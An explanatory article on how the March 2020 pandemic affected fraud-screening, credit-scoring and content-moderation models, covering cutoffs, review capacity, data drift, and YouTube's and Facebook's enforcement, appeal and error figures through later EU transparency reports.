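# The 2020 pandemic shock to fraud, credit and content moderation models

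## How scores, cutoffs and human reviewers shared the work, and what changed in March 2020

In March 2020 the COVID-19 pandemic disrupted three kinds of automated decision system. Card companies and online shops used statistical models to spot fraudulent payments, lenders used them to estimate which borrowers would repay, and platforms such as Facebook and YouTube used them to find posts and videos that broke their rules. Engineers had built the models from records of earlier behaviour, and people checked part of the output. Within a few weeks, shoppers moved online, governments and lenders let borrowers pause payments, and platforms sent human reviewers home.

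A bad result does not always mean that the model broke, because it can come from a poor score, a badly placed cutoff, or a shortage of people to review doubtful cases. Telling these causes apart takes some knowledge of how scores, cutoffs and reviewers worked together before the pandemic.

### From score to decision

Each of these systems gives a case a score, a number that indicates how likely a payment is to be fraudulent, a borrower to default or a post to break the rules. A higher score usually means more risk, but consumer credit scores run the other way. On the FICO scale, the best known in the United States, scores go from 300 to 850 and a higher number means a safer borrower. The score affects a case only after someone sets a cutoff, the value at which treatment changes. Many systems have two cutoffs. They let cases on the safe side of one through untouched and automatically refuse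 or remove cases on the risky side of the other. A person decides the cases in between, in the review band.

The division of work between scores and staff is well documented in lending. US bank examiners use *Scoring and Modeling* (2024), a manual chapter from the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which supervises banks. The chapter's text dates from March 2007. A bank extends credit to applicants who score at or above its cutoff and refuses those below it, though some banks have staff review applications that fall within a set band of scores. Managers set the cutoff by weighing the revenue from approving more people against the losses from those extra approvals. Their choice therefore depends on an expected loss rate, which is estimated from past lending. A typical sample for developing a model contains at least 1,000 accounts that performed well, 1,000 that went bad and about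 750 rejected applicants, for whom the modeller has to guess what would have happened.

The Fraud Detection Handbook's *Credit card fraud detection system* describes several layers of checks. The payment terminal first checks the PIN, the balance and the status of the card, and fixed rules then block plainly suspicious payments, all within milliseconds. Once a payment has gone through, hand-written scoring rules and a trained model compare it with the cardholder's history, such as average spending, the number of purchases that day and the place of the last one. The most suspicious payments trigger alerts to investigators, who phone the cardholder, record the payment as genuine or fraudulent, and feed the answer back into the system as training data.

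Human reviewers can check only a few alerts a day. In *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection*, Carcillo, Le Borgne and colleagues (2018) worked with the payment processor Worldline on a stream in which about 0.2% of transactions were fraudulent. Their system raised 100 alerts a day, a quota based on cost and how the work was organized. This quota creates an implicit cutoff at the score of the hundredth riskiest case. When customers change their habits and many honest payments start to look odd, a fixed cutoff makes the queue longer, while a quota keeps it the same length but lets the honest payments displace real frauds. Review capacity, the number of cases that human reviewers can decide in a given time, limits both designs.

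A false positive is an honest payment that the system flags or blocks. Tax, de Vries and colleagues (2021), drawing on their experience at the travel site Booking.com, explain in *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* that who is harmed depends on which side of the cutoff the payment falls. It may be blocked automatically, which hurts a genuine customer, or investigated, which wastes an investigator's time. A shop that refuses a payment may also never find out whether the customer was honest, so it learns less about its mistakes as it blocks more payments automatically.

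Platforms combined models and people in a similar way. *Hard Questions* (Bickert and Fishman, 2018), written by Facebook's heads of content policy and counterterrorism policy, described the tool the company used on posts that might support ISIS or al-Qaeda. The tool scored posts so that reviewers saw the most likely violations first. Facebook removed a post automatically only when the tool's confidence was high enough that it would be more accurate than a human reviewer, and specialists still judged most posts. The company held back automatic removals until people could appeal them. YouTube's models also flagged potentially harmful videos for human review. Where a model's score was inconclusive, reviewers limited both over-enforcement (removing content that breaks no rule) and under-enforcement (leaving up content that breaks one).

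### Ranking, calibration and two kinds of drift

A model can rank cases well and still be poorly calibrated. Rank ordering is its ability to place riskier cases above safer ones. FICO scores, for instance, rank consumers by how likely they are to fall seriously behind on a debt in the next 24 months. Calibration is how closely the risk implied by a score matches the share of cases that turn out bad. If a lender takes a score of 680 to mean a 3% chance of default, the score is well calibrated when about three in every hundred borrowers with that score default.

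A score can rank borrowers correctly even when the lender's estimate of their default risk is wrong. According to the FDIC, the ranking from a credit bureau's score generally holds from one bank to the next, but the actual odds of default at each score vary between banks and portfolios. The odds can also change over time. If a recession doubles the default rate at every score, the ranking is as good as before, but a lender that keeps its old cutoff approves people who are twice as likely to default as it expects, so it underestimates its losses.

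Two further terms describe how conditions can come to differ from those in a model's training data. In both definitions, X stands for the features of a case and Y for its outcome. In covariate shift, the mix of cases, P(X), changes, but the link between features and outcome, P(Y|X), stays the same. For example, cardholders who had always bought groceries in a shop might start ordering them online, with online grocery orders no more likely to be fraudulent than before. In concept drift, P(Y|X) itself changes. Facebook's ban on hand sanitizer advertisements on 19 March 2020 is a pure example, because an advertisement that had been acceptable the day before now broke the rules with its wording unchanged.

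*CaDrift* (2026), a paper on simulating drifting data, treats covariate shift as a "virtual" form of concept drift, whereas *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) keeps the two apart and calls covariate shift "feature drift". Separating them is useful because a monitoring team can detect a change in the features immediately, by comparing this week's inputs with last year's. A change in the link between features and outcomes appears only in the prediction errors, which can't be measured until the outcomes are known. That may take only a phone call for an alerted card payment, but it can take two years for a credit score.

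Covariate shift can cause two problems even though the old relationship between inputs and outcomes still holds. The model may have learned from very few examples of a kind of case that has suddenly become common, so its scores for those cases are little better than guesses. Even if every score is right, the new mix can push far more cases past a cutoff than reviewers can handle.

These problems were known before 2020. *Dataset shift quantification for credit card fraud detection* (2019) had measured covariate shift in Belgian card payments between March and May 2015, and the FDIC had long warned examiners that cutoffs and models lose predictive power as the economy changes. Under its guidance, a bank could leave the model alone if the shift in behaviour was small and likely to be short. If the shift was large and lasting, the bank could lend to a narrower group, obtain a newer model or,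 most commonly, move the cutoff. In March 2020 the shift was large, and nobody knew how long it would last.

### What a shortage of reviewers does: an invented example

Losing reviewers can raise the number of errors even if the model and the posts stay the same. The figures that follow are invented.

In a hypothetical example, a platform sends 10,000 posts a day to reviewers who are always right. Of these posts, 40% break the rules, so the reviewers remove 4,000 and leave up 6,000. Review capacity then falls to 2,000 posts a day. If the remaining 8,000 posts break the rules at the same rate, 3,200 of them are violations and 4,800 are not. The platform would wrongly remove 4,800 posts if it removed all 8,000, and would leave 3,200 violations online if it removed none.

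It can do better by using the score. Sort the 8,000 posts into four groups of 2,000, from the highest scores to the lowest, and suppose that the share of violations in them is 70%, 50%, 30% and 10%. That again makes 3,200 in all. The platform can lower its cutoff for automatic removal one group at a time:

| Posts removed without review | Wrongful removals | Violations left up | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
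| None | 0 | 3,200 | 3,200 |
| Highest-scored 2,000 | 600 | 1,800 | 2,400 |
| Highest-scored 4,000 | 1,600 | 800 | 2,400 |
| Highest-scored 6,000 | 3,000 | 200 | 3,200 |
| All 8,000 | 4,800 | 0 | 4,800 |

Each step down the table leaves fewer violations online but wrongly removes more posts. A score that ranks posts well reduces the total errors, though no cutoff brings them back to zero. If the score were no better than chance within this group, removing 4,000 posts would produce 2,400 wrongful removals and leave 1,600 violations online, for a total of 4,000 errors, compared with 2,400 using the actual score.

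The point at which a platform should stop removing posts depends on how harmful each kind of error is. Let p be the chance that a post breaks the rules, a the harm of wrongly removing a post and b the harm of wrongly leaving one up. The average harm is (1 − p)a from removal and pb from inaction, so removal is better when p is greater than a/(a + b). If the two harms are equal, the threshold is 50%. If a missed violation is four times as harmful as a wrongful removal, the threshold drops to 20%, and the platform should remove the top three groups and accept 3,000 wrongful removals. This is why a platform might sensibly automate more for child exploitation than for nudity. The rule needs calibrated scores, because p has to be a real probability and a score that only ranks posts can't show where to stop.

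Neither assumption holds exactly. Reviewers make mistakes, and Facebook's rule for automatic removal was based on the assumption that a model could sometimes be more accurate than they were. Platforms also prioritize posts for review rather than choosing them at random. Meta, Facebook's parent company, says it puts severe, fast-spreading and probable violations first. Suppose the remaining reviewers take the likeliest cases and find 1,500 violations among their 2,000 posts. The other 8,000 posts then contain 2,500 violations, instead of the 3,200 expected under random selection. Leaving them all up does less harm than it would under random selection, but removing them all does more, because 5,500 posts are wrongly removed.

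### March 2020

Italy went into national lockdown on 10 March, and the World Health Organization declared a pandemic the next day. California ordered residents to stay at home on 19 March, and the United Kingdom followed on 23 March. With shops closed, much everyday buying moved to card-not-present payments, which are made online or by phone without the physical card. Fraud models that compare each purchase with the cardholder's past purchases began to register many honest customers as unusual at the same time.

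Relief for borrowers came in the same weeks. On 22 March US bank regulators encouraged lenders to work with customers affected by the pandemic. The CARES Act, which became law on 27 March, gave people with federally backed mortgages the right to pause or reduce their payments (forbearance) for up to 180 days, with a possible extension of another 180. It also suspended payments on federally held student loans and restricted how lenders could report paused loans to credit bureaus.

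The platforms had moved slightly earlier, after some hesitation. On 12 March The Intercept (2020) quoted an employee of the outsourcing firm Accenture, whose whole team of more than 20 contractors had orders not to work from home. Facebook told the site that some review had to take place in the office "for safety, privacy and legal reasons". On the evening of 16 March Facebook (2020) changed its position and announced that it would work with its partner firms to send all contract content reviewers home that week.

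YouTube (2020) had posted its own notice earlier the same day, at 17:00 UTC. The notice described fewer staff in the office "in certain sites" and more reliance on technology for work that reviewers normally did. Twitter (2020) was less direct, reporting on 16 March that it was making greater use of automation against abusive and manipulative content. It had already told all employees worldwide that they must work from home. It promised to keep paying contractors who could not work from home, but did not say how many of its reviewers this included.

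Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, explained why reviewers could not simply work from home in a press call on 18 March (transcript in Facebook, 2020). They worked for outside companies, so Facebook had to negotiate any new arrangement with those companies first. The work could be distressing, especially posts about suicide, and the offices provided mental-health support and compulsory breaks that would be hard to enforce at home. Some queues also exposed users' private data. According to Google's *Actions to reduce the need for people to come into our offices*, people there could also do certain jobs only on site, because the work required access to the most sensitive content or account data.

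Facebook divided the work by severity. It moved the review of content involving suicide and self-injury, child exploitation and terrorism to full-time employees, and assigned more people to it. Contractors at home would get material that was less upsetting. Zuckerberg conceded that this took effort away from everything else, and that Facebook might be "a little less effective in the near term" in categories with less immediate danger.

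All three companies told users to expect mistakes, though of somewhat different kinds. YouTube would let automated systems remove some videos without human review, and it warned that removals would rise and would include videos that broke no rule. Google's companion notice attributed this to systems "configured deliberately to identify content that may violate our policies". That setting is sensible when reviewers check what the model flags and reject the false positives, but without that check the system removes the false positives too. YouTube softened the consequences by withholding strikes (penalties that count against a channel) unless it had high confidence in the violation. This reduced the harm of each wrongful removal, so YouTube could tolerate more of them. Twitter made a comparable concession by ruling out permanent suspensions based on automation alone.

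On 16 March Facebook said it might respond more slowly and make more mistakes, but it expected no noticeable effect on users. On 19 March it wrote that it would rely more on automation to remove content and disable accounts, that reviews would take longer, and that it would "not get to some reports at all". People whose posts were removed could register their disagreement, but the company would probably not review the posts again. Facebook was therefore predicting both wrongful removals and missed violations while closing most of the appeals process that normally corrected wrongful removals. It had also warned advertisers on 18 March of more wrongly rejected advertisements.

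These notices are good evidence of what the companies planned but not of how much damage followed, because they came before any results. Zuckerberg pointed out that 98% or 99% of the terrorist content Facebook took down was found by its systems before anyone saw it, and concluded that in such a category the company would not miss much more with fewer people. That conclusion deserves some suspicion, because the percentage leaves out whatever both the systems and the reviewers missed. The systems also did not decide alone on everything they found. In 2018, when Facebook already reported a figure above 99% for ISIS and al-Qaeda content, Bickert and Fishman still relied on specialists to decide on most of the posts that their new tool scored.

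Zuckerberg was more cautious about the longer run, because the training of the models would degrade. Each new version of a model learns from reviewers' decisions, so losing reviewers cuts off the supply of fresh labels and can, after a delay, make the model worse. At a briefing in February 2021, Facebook policy manager Varun Reddy said that sending reviewers home had fractured this feedback loop and affected how well the AI worked over time, Quartz reported. Facebook had begun to reverse the shortage by 21 April 2020, when it announced that a small number of reviewers would return to offices voluntarily in the coming weeks.

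### Three different disturbances

Fraud screening suffered first from changed inputs, as customers bought different things through different channels. This is covariate shift if the risk of each kind of purchase stayed the same, which it may not have. Tax and colleagues distinguish natural drift, in which genuine users change their behaviour, from adversarial drift, in which fraudsters adapt to the defences. The influx of new online shoppers also made it easier for fraudsters to go unnoticed. A rise in false positives or missed fraud beyond what the growth of online buying alone would produce would be evidence that screening had got worse.

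In content moderation the sudden change was the loss of reviewers. A model would have given the same video the same score on 15 March and 17 March, but a platform could now remove the video at a score that would previously have sent it to a reviewer. More wrongful removals in the following months would therefore not show that the model had become worse at recognizing violations. The effect of losing reviewers can't be fully separated from changes in the model's accuracy, since people were also posting about new subjects and the platforms were writing new rules about the virus, as with the hand sanitizer advertisements.

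Relief policy altered the payment records used to calculate credit scores, which lenders also use to check whether the scores are accurate. A borrower who lost her job in April 2020 and obtained forbearance might have no missed payments on file, where in an earlier recession she would have had several. Her score would not fall, and it would still appear accurate while the relief lasted, because the relief also prevented the default that the score would otherwise have failed to predict.

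## What YouTube's and Facebook's own enforcement figures show

In August 2020, YouTube and Facebook published their regular counts of removed content for April to June, the first full quarter after they lost much of their review capacity. YouTube removed almost twice as many videos as in the previous quarter. Facebook acted on more than twice as much hate speech, but only about half as much content involving suicide and self-injury.

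Removal counts include both correct and mistaken removals, and neither company published the share that were mistaken. Evidence about mistakes has to come from appeals, reinstatements (removed content restored after an appeal or a second look) and the companies' own accounts of what they chose to do.

### YouTube's decision to over-enforce

In *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020), YouTube described two ways to manage with far fewer reviewers. It could have scaled back its automated systems and limited enforcement to what the remaining reviewers could check. That would have kept its decisions accurate but left more violating videos online. Instead, it let the systems "cast a wider net" and remove videos without human review, knowing that some of them broke no rules. The invented example of the 8,000 unreviewed posts involves the same trade-off.

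YouTube accepted lower accuracy for violent extremism and child safety than in other areas, and removals in those two areas more than tripled. The child-safety removals included dares, challenges and other innocently posted videos that might endanger minors. The post doesn't give cutoffs, and uploads of such videos may also have increased. But YouTube said outright that it removed more innocent content in these areas, so the direction of the change is clear.

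The company also tried to limit the harm to creators. It kept its March promise to withhold most strikes for content removed without human review, and assigned extra resources to quickly handle the additional appeals it expected.

YouTube says in the post that, in an ordinary quarter, its systems flag millions of videos that reviewers then find to be within the rules. YouTube was removing about 6 million videos a quarter at the time, which suggests that removing videos more broadly could produce many mistakes. In the second quarter of 2020, it removed 5.3 million more videos than in the first.

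The rise in removals is compatible with a very large number of errors, far more than the number YouTube later reversed. If the systems flagged the same videos as they would have before, and reviewers had previously checked every flag, then all 5.3 million extra removals would be mistakes, because reviewers would already have been removing every flagged video that deserved it. Those assumptions are too strong. People may have uploaded more violating videos during lockdown, broader flagging probably caught some violations that the systems used to miss, and reviewers may never have checked every flag.

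### Appeals and reinstatements

YouTube's removals rose from 6.1 million in the first quarter to 11.4 million in the second, according to the trade news site Tubefilter (2020). That is 1.9 times as many, although YouTube's post described the number as more than double. Appeals rose from 165,941 to 325,439, as the Ghanaian news site MyJoyOnline reported, and reinstatements roughly quadrupled.

The table adds two other quarters. The figures for late 2019 come from Android Central's *YouTube removed nearly 6 million videos for violations in a three-month period*. The last row covers a quarter that Google's *Transparency Report* showed in March 2025, well after the reviewers had returned. The percentages are calculated from the counts.

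| Period | Removed | Appealed | Reinstated | Share of removals appealed | Reinstatements per 100 appeals | Share of removals reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oct–Dec 2019 | 5,887,021 | 108,779 | 23,471 | 1.8% | 22 | 0.4% |
| Jan–Mar 2020 | 6.1 million | 165,941 | about 41,000 | 2.7% | 25 | 0.7% |
| Apr–Jun 2020 | 11.4 million | 325,439 | over 160,000 | 2.9% | about 50 | 1.4% |
| A later quarter (displayed March 2025) | 9,456,987 | 482,453 | 72,301 | 5.1% | 15 | 0.8% |

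Appeals nearly doubled in the second quarter of 2020, mostly because removals did. Creators appealed 2.9% of removals, up from 2.7%. About half of appeals succeeded, up from a quarter.

Both earlier rows are imperfect baselines. The first quarter of 2020 includes the last two weeks of March, when YouTube was already removing videos without review. The figures for late 2019 predate a change in counting. Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes*, a log of revisions to the data, records that in June 2020 the company stopped counting appeals against other penalties, such as age restrictions, and corrected some removals that it had wrongly listed as reinstated.

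YouTube's data also can't show how many decisions passed from people to machines. The automatic flagging category records only how a video first came to YouTube's attention, not who decided to remove it. Nearly 5.3 million of the removals in late 2019, or 90%, were in this category. Android Central took that to mean that no person was involved, which the category can't confirm.

A September 2020 news story on MyJoyOnline treated the higher success rate as a sign that the AI systems had been over-zealous. But the rate could have risen without any change to the models once reviewers were no longer discarding the models' false positives.

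### Why none of these rates is the error rate

Half of the appeals against YouTube's removals succeeded, but the error rate among all removals is likely to be lower. Creators who are sure they followed the rules have more reason to appeal than people who upload spam in bulk. Applying the appeal success rate to all removals would give 5.7 million wrongful removals in three months, which is probably too high.

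The share of removals that YouTube reversed, 1.4%, has the opposite fault. It understates wrongful removals because it leaves out those that creators did not appeal. Some creators will have abandoned their channels or missed the notice, and others will have decided that an old video was not worth the trouble.

Waiving strikes makes both rates harder to interpret. A strike gives a creator a reason to appeal even over a video that hardly matters. Without one, some wrongly treated creators would have let the removal stand, and the 1.4% would not include them. Creators with weak cases who would have appealed only to escape the penalty may also have decided not to, which would have raised the success rate even if the models and reviewers made no more mistakes than before. The share of removals appealed did not fall, so if the waiver did discourage appeals, something else offset the effect, possibly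 a larger number of creators with good cases.

Timing is a smaller problem. Google gives creators 30 days to appeal and counts each appeal or reinstatement in the quarter when it happens. Some of the reinstatements in April to June were therefore of videos removed in March, but some videos removed in June were reinstated in July or later, which partly offsets this.

*Accounting for Trust and Safety* (Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison, 2026), a theoretical paper from Meta, uses such figures more modestly, to put a lower bound on the error rate. Let D be the number of removals in some group, F the number that were wrong, and R the number that the platform reversed after an appeal. If every reversed removal really was wrong, R can't be larger than F, so the error rate F/D is at least R/D. This bound holds even if the people who appeal are unrepresentative, though it may then be far below the true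 rate.

Platforms sometimes restore a post for reasons other than a mistaken removal, such as goodwill or new evidence from the user. If such cases make up a share ε of all reversals, then F is at least (1 − ε)R. With YouTube's figures, the second-quarter error rate would be at least 1.4% if every reinstatement corrected an error, and at least 1.1% if one in five did not.

YouTube's published counts don't strictly satisfy the conditions for this proof. As Agarwal and colleagues stress, the reversals have to belong to the same group of removals, and counts by calendar quarter can make the bound invalid. Pooling the first two quarters of 2020 puts March removals and their April reversals in the same period. Over those two quarters, YouTube reversed just over 200,000 of 17.5 million removals, or about 1.1%. It is therefore reasonable to treat roughly 1% as a lower bound, but not as an estimate.

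The true error rate depends almost entirely on the 11.1 million removals that nobody appealed. If 5% of those were wrong, YouTube wrongly removed about 710,000 videos in the quarter, or 6% of all removals. If 20% were wrong, the number is about 2.4 million, or 21%. The appeal figures are the same in both cases, so they don't show how much errors rose. They do support the claim that errors rose, particularly since YouTube said beforehand that they would and later that they had.

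### After reviewers came back

In September 2020 Neal Mohan, YouTube's chief product officer, told the *Financial Times* that the company was bringing back more human reviewers. Tubefilter quoted him describing "machines who couldn't be as precise as humans". YouTube had written in August that it was sending returning reviewers to the areas where they would have the most effect. The decision to restore human checks is evidence that YouTube valued them, but not that its models had deteriorated since March, because Mohan was comparing machines with people rather than with the same machines before the pandemic.

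YouTube's removals had not fallen back to their old level by 2025. YouTube removed 9.5 million videos in the quarter that Google displayed in March 2025. According to Google's *Transparency Center*, it removed more than 20.7 million in the second half of that year, or about 10 million a quarter. A high number of removals therefore does not by itself show over-enforcement. In the quarter displayed in March 2025, creators appealed a larger share of removals than in spring 2020 but won far less often, and YouTube reversed 0.8% of removals instead of 1.4%.

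One would expect a lower success rate when more people appeal, because more of the cases are weak. The fall in the share of removals reversed is harder to explain that way, since more appeals should uncover more mistakes. The fall is consistent with greater accuracy once people were checking again, but models, rules and appeal forms also changed over the several years between the two quarters.

Google's log also gives an idea of how far off the counts can be. Because of bugs in its reporting system, Google revised its count of reinstatements for July to September 2023 down by 15%, from 31,183 to 26,483. An error of that size would matter in a comparison of two ordinary quarters, but it could not account for a fourfold increase in early 2020.

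### Facebook and Instagram: gains and losses by category

Facebook's main measure is content actioned, the number of items it removed, covered with a warning or otherwise acted on. Guy Rosen, then the company's vice president for integrity, reported in *Community Standards Enforcement Report, August 2020* (2020) that this number rose in some categories and fell in others in spring 2020. His *Community Standards Enforcement Report, November 2020* (2020) added figures for the next quarter.

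| Content actioned | Jan–Mar 2020 | Apr–Jun 2020 | Jul–Sep 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech, Facebook | 9.6 million | 22.5 million | 22.1 million |
| Hate speech, Instagram | 808,900 | 3.3 million | 6.5 million |
| Suicide and self-injury, Instagram | 1.3 million | 275,000 | 1.3 million |
| Child nudity and exploitation, Instagram | 1.0 million | 479,400 | 1.0 million |

On Facebook itself, actions on suicide and self-injury content fell from 1.7 million in the first quarter to 911,000 in the second, according to the data sheet for Facebook's *Community Standards Enforcement Report August 2020* (2020). Actions on terrorism content rose from 6.3 million to 8.7 million over the same period.

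Rosen attributed the rise in Facebook's hate speech figures to better technology. In the first quarter, Facebook had expanded automation in Spanish, Arabic and Indonesian and improved its English detection. In the second, it made further improvements in English, Spanish and Burmese. Some of this work therefore began before reviewers went home or was unrelated to their absence. On Instagram, the company extended its detection tools in English and Spanish.

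He also pointed to a higher proactive rate, the share of actioned content that Facebook found before any user reported it. For hate speech on Facebook, it rose from 89% to 95%. But the rate can also rise when a platform handles fewer user reports, as Facebook had warned it would, because its own finds then make up a larger share of the content it acts on.

The counts are evidence against that explanation for hate speech. Applying the percentages to the totals gives about 8.5 million items that Facebook found first in the first quarter and 21.4 million in the second. The number that users reported first stayed at around 1.1 million. Almost all of the increase therefore came from automated detection, and the work on user reports of hate speech did not shrink.

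That still doesn't show how many of the 22.5 million actions were correct. The count would rise if Facebook improved its model, but also if it let the system act alone on lower scores, and Rosen's phrase "improvements to our automation capabilities" could describe either change. The count was still 22.1 million in the third quarter, when more reviewers were working, so the increase did not come simply from a stopgap that Facebook dropped once reviewers returned. This doesn't show that the removals were correct, however, because Facebook could also have kept a mistaken removal policy.

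Rosen attributed the declines in the categories that fell to a shortage of reviewers. Facebook relied heavily on reviewers to judge suicide and self-injury content and child exploitation, and their decisions also helped the technology that finds identical or nearly identical copies. One decision can therefore lead to the removal of many posts, so losing reviewers can reduce the count by more than the number of cases they would have handled themselves.

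The fall is striking because Facebook had tried hardest to protect these categories, assigning them to full-time employees in March. Rosen said that reviewers prioritized the most harmful content within each category, which may be true. A count that weights every item equally can halve even if reviewers still deal with most of the serious harm. Facebook published no breakdown by severity that would test his statement.

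On Instagram, actions on suicide content and child exploitation returned to about their first-quarter levels in the third quarter, as Facebook regained reviewers. This supports the view that the reviewer shortage was the main cause of the drop. Actions on hate speech had no comparable dip and recovery. A change in what people posted is a less plausible explanation, because it would have had to reduce only the categories that depended most on reviewers and then reverse within three months.

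### How Meta's corrections change the picture

Part of the fall in suicide and self-injury content resulted from how Facebook classified it. According to *Corrections and adjustments*, Meta's log of changes to its figures, Facebook had taken action on some of this content in 2020 under its policy on violent and graphic material. When Facebook regained some review capacity in early September, it found that the content broke its suicide and self-injury policy and reclassified it. In further entries in 2021, Meta extended the reclassification to Facebook's 2020 figures and to Instagram's for the second quarter.

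Meta's log doesn't include the revised totals, but Facebook acted on more suicide and self-injury content in spring 2020 than the 911,000 items originally reported. The system caught the additional items but mislabeled the violation. This is much less serious than leaving them online, though the wrong label may have affected what help or warning the user received. The shortage of reviewers also damaged the data, because a model trained on the uncorrected labels would have learned to classify some images of self-harm as general violence.

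In November 2020 Meta noted that it had changed its rules to remove more types of graphic suicide and self-injury content, so some of the third-quarter increase came from the wider rule, not from the return of reviewers. Together with the earlier correction, this makes the dip and rebound in this category less sharp than the first reports implied. Instagram's figures for child nudity and exploitation were revised very little; the second-quarter count went from 479,400 to 481,000.

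Meta later stopped counting content it called cruel and insensitive in its hate speech figures, and adjusted the totals back to the end of 2019. This lowered Instagram's second-quarter figure from 3.3 million to 3.2 million. Since the adjustment applied to the quarters before and after the shock, it does not explain the jump between them.

### What Facebook stopped measuring

Unlike YouTube's appeals, Facebook's do not give a useful minimum for the number of wrongful removals in the same months. Appeals on Facebook dropped sharply because the company often could not offer them. People could still tell Facebook that they disagreed, and Rosen wrote that the company reviewed many of these cases and restored content where appropriate. But Facebook did not count these cases as appeals until the second quarter of 2022, when Meta began to include every case it submitted for another review.

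The loss of appeals means that the figures for the period of most interest can't be compared directly with earlier ones. A drop in appeals can look like a drop in complaints, and a drop in restored content can look like greater accuracy, when both happened because no one was available to review appeals. In Agarwal and colleagues' terms, R fell while F may have grown.

Facebook also lost some of its information on the content it missed. It measures this by prevalence, the estimated percentage of views that go to violating content. The estimate depends on reviewers too, because they label the content in a sample of views. In the second quarter, Facebook produced no prevalence figure for violent and graphic content or for adult nudity and sexual activity. Rosen said the company had prioritized removing harmful content over measurement.

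The number of removals can fall because people posted less violating content or because the platform missed more of it. Prevalence helps distinguish the two, since it would go down in the first case and up in the second.

For the categories where actions fell, Facebook published only an upper limit on prevalence. It estimated that less than 0.05% of views were of content that broke its suicide and self-injury rules, and gave the same limit for child nudity and exploitation. Such content could have risen fourfold, from 0.01% to 0.04% of all views, without changing the published figure. The first global estimate of hate speech prevalence on Facebook was 0.10% to 0.11% for July to September 2020, so there was no earlier figure to compare it with.

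When Facebook resumed its estimate for violent and graphic content, it first put the third-quarter figure at 0.05% to 0.06% of views, then raised it to about 0.07% in February 2021. The revision is as large as many of the quarterly changes the measure is meant to detect.

Rosen promised an independent audit of the published numbers, starting in 2021. An audit can find counting errors, but it can't supply estimates that Facebook didn't make or show how appeals the company didn't hear would have turned out.

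### What platforms publish about mistakes now

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) now requires platforms to report the accuracy and error rate of their automated moderation, according to the European Commission. The law doesn't define accuracy, as Agarwal and colleagues point out, and Meta and Google reported it quite differently for the first half of 2025.

Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) includes an "automation overturn rate", the percentage of automated actions that Meta later reversed. The rate was 4.1% across Facebook and Instagram. Meta followed the actions from one six-month period until the end of July and counted only reversals of those actions, which avoids the mismatch between quarters in YouTube's data. The rate can still miss errors when people don't appeal, and Meta cautioned that some errors are never reversed and that a restoration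 doesn't always mean the original action was wrong.

For ordinary Facebook posts, the rate ranged from 5.9% in Slovenian to 24.7% in Maltese, with English at 10.7% and Italian at 23.1%. Every language was above the combined 4.1%, presumably because that figure also covers many other actions that Meta rarely reverses. A combined figure like this can hide a large problem for speakers of one language.

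Success rates also varied by subject. Facebook received 2.25 million complaints about removed posts in the EU and restored 786,034 posts, or 35 for every 100 complaints. The figure was 55 for adult nudity and sexual activity and 12 for hateful conduct. A platform's overall success rate can therefore change just because it removes a different mix of content. This may explain some of YouTube's jump from 25% to 50% in 2020, since removals for child safety and violent extremism grew faster than the rest.

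For YouTube, Google's *EU Digital Services Act (EU DSA) Biannual VLOSE/VLOP Transparency Report* (2025) instead gave the violative view rate, the estimated share of views that go to videos that break the rules. This was 0.10% to 0.12% worldwide in the first quarter of 2025 and 0.14% to 0.15% in the second. Like Facebook's prevalence, it measures under-enforcement. A platform could lower this rate by removing any video that looked remotely doubtful, which is roughly what YouTube did in 2020. For Google Maps, human reviewers checked a random sample of contributions and found that 88% of automated decisions were correct, according to the same report.

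From the second half of 2025 the EU has required a common template that includes accuracy, precision and recall. Precision is the share of a system's removals that were right, and recall is the share of all violations that it caught. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, examined the first reports from eight platforms:

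| Platforms' own figures | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.52 |
| Instagram | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.73 |
| YouTube (excluding ads) | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.0015 |

Accuracy is almost useless as a measure here because most posts break no rule, and a system is right every time it leaves one of them alone. In a hypothetical set of a million posts with 1,000 violations, a system with Facebook's precision and recall would catch 520 violations, miss 480 and wrongly remove about 22 posts. With about 500 errors in a million decisions, it would be 99.95% accurate despite missing nearly half of the violations.

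YouTube's precision implies that about one automated removal in seven was wrong. Its recall implies that automation caught only 15 in every 10,000 violations, yet Google also says automated systems first detect the overwhelming majority of violating videos. Both can be true only if they measure different things, for instance if the recall figure covers only decisions made with no person involved.

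Trujillo and colleagues found contradictions on that point between the platforms' reports and the EU's public database, in which platforms must record each moderation decision. Facebook and Instagram described extensive automated moderation in their reports but did not label any database entry as fully automated. YouTube reported taking about 30 million actions against user content on its own initiative, but the database contained 170,000. More than five years after the first lockdowns, the public records still don't consistently show whether a machine or a person made a decision.

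The figures illustrate how far reversals can fall short of actual errors. YouTube's 14% error rate for automated removals is about 18 times the 0.8% of removals that it reversed in the quarter displayed in March 2025. The ratio can't be applied to 2020, because the two figures cover different periods, places and types of decision. But it makes it plausible that the error rate in spring 2020 was well above 1.4%.

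The number of successful appeals can still be large. In *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), the European Commission reported that platforms had reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions users appealed, or about 50 million.

Besides appeals data, Meta reports precision, the share of removals that were correct. *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) gave its first worldwide figures, more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram, so about one removal in ten was a mistake. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) put the figures at around 91% and 92% by mid-2026. These cover decisions by people as well as machines, which may be why they are lower than the precision Meta reported to the EU for its automated systems alone.

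Meta describes the method in *Precision* (2025). Reviewers label a sample of the content that the company acted on, sometimes with two people judging the same item and a third settling disagreements. The sample includes removals that nobody contested, and the lack of such data makes YouTube's 2020 figures hard to interpret. However, Meta's own reviewers apply the company's reading of the rules, and the measure does not yet cover every kind of enforcement.

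Other recent statements are harder to use. In August 2025, Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) reported that US enforcement mistakes had fallen by more than 75% since the company began a campaign against over-enforcement that January. Without a starting rate, the number of remaining mistakes is unknown, and the count would also fall if Meta removed less. *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) disclosed that a bug had more than doubled the number of false positives for a very brief period in late 2025, but said that the company's rate of mistakes had otherwise held steady.

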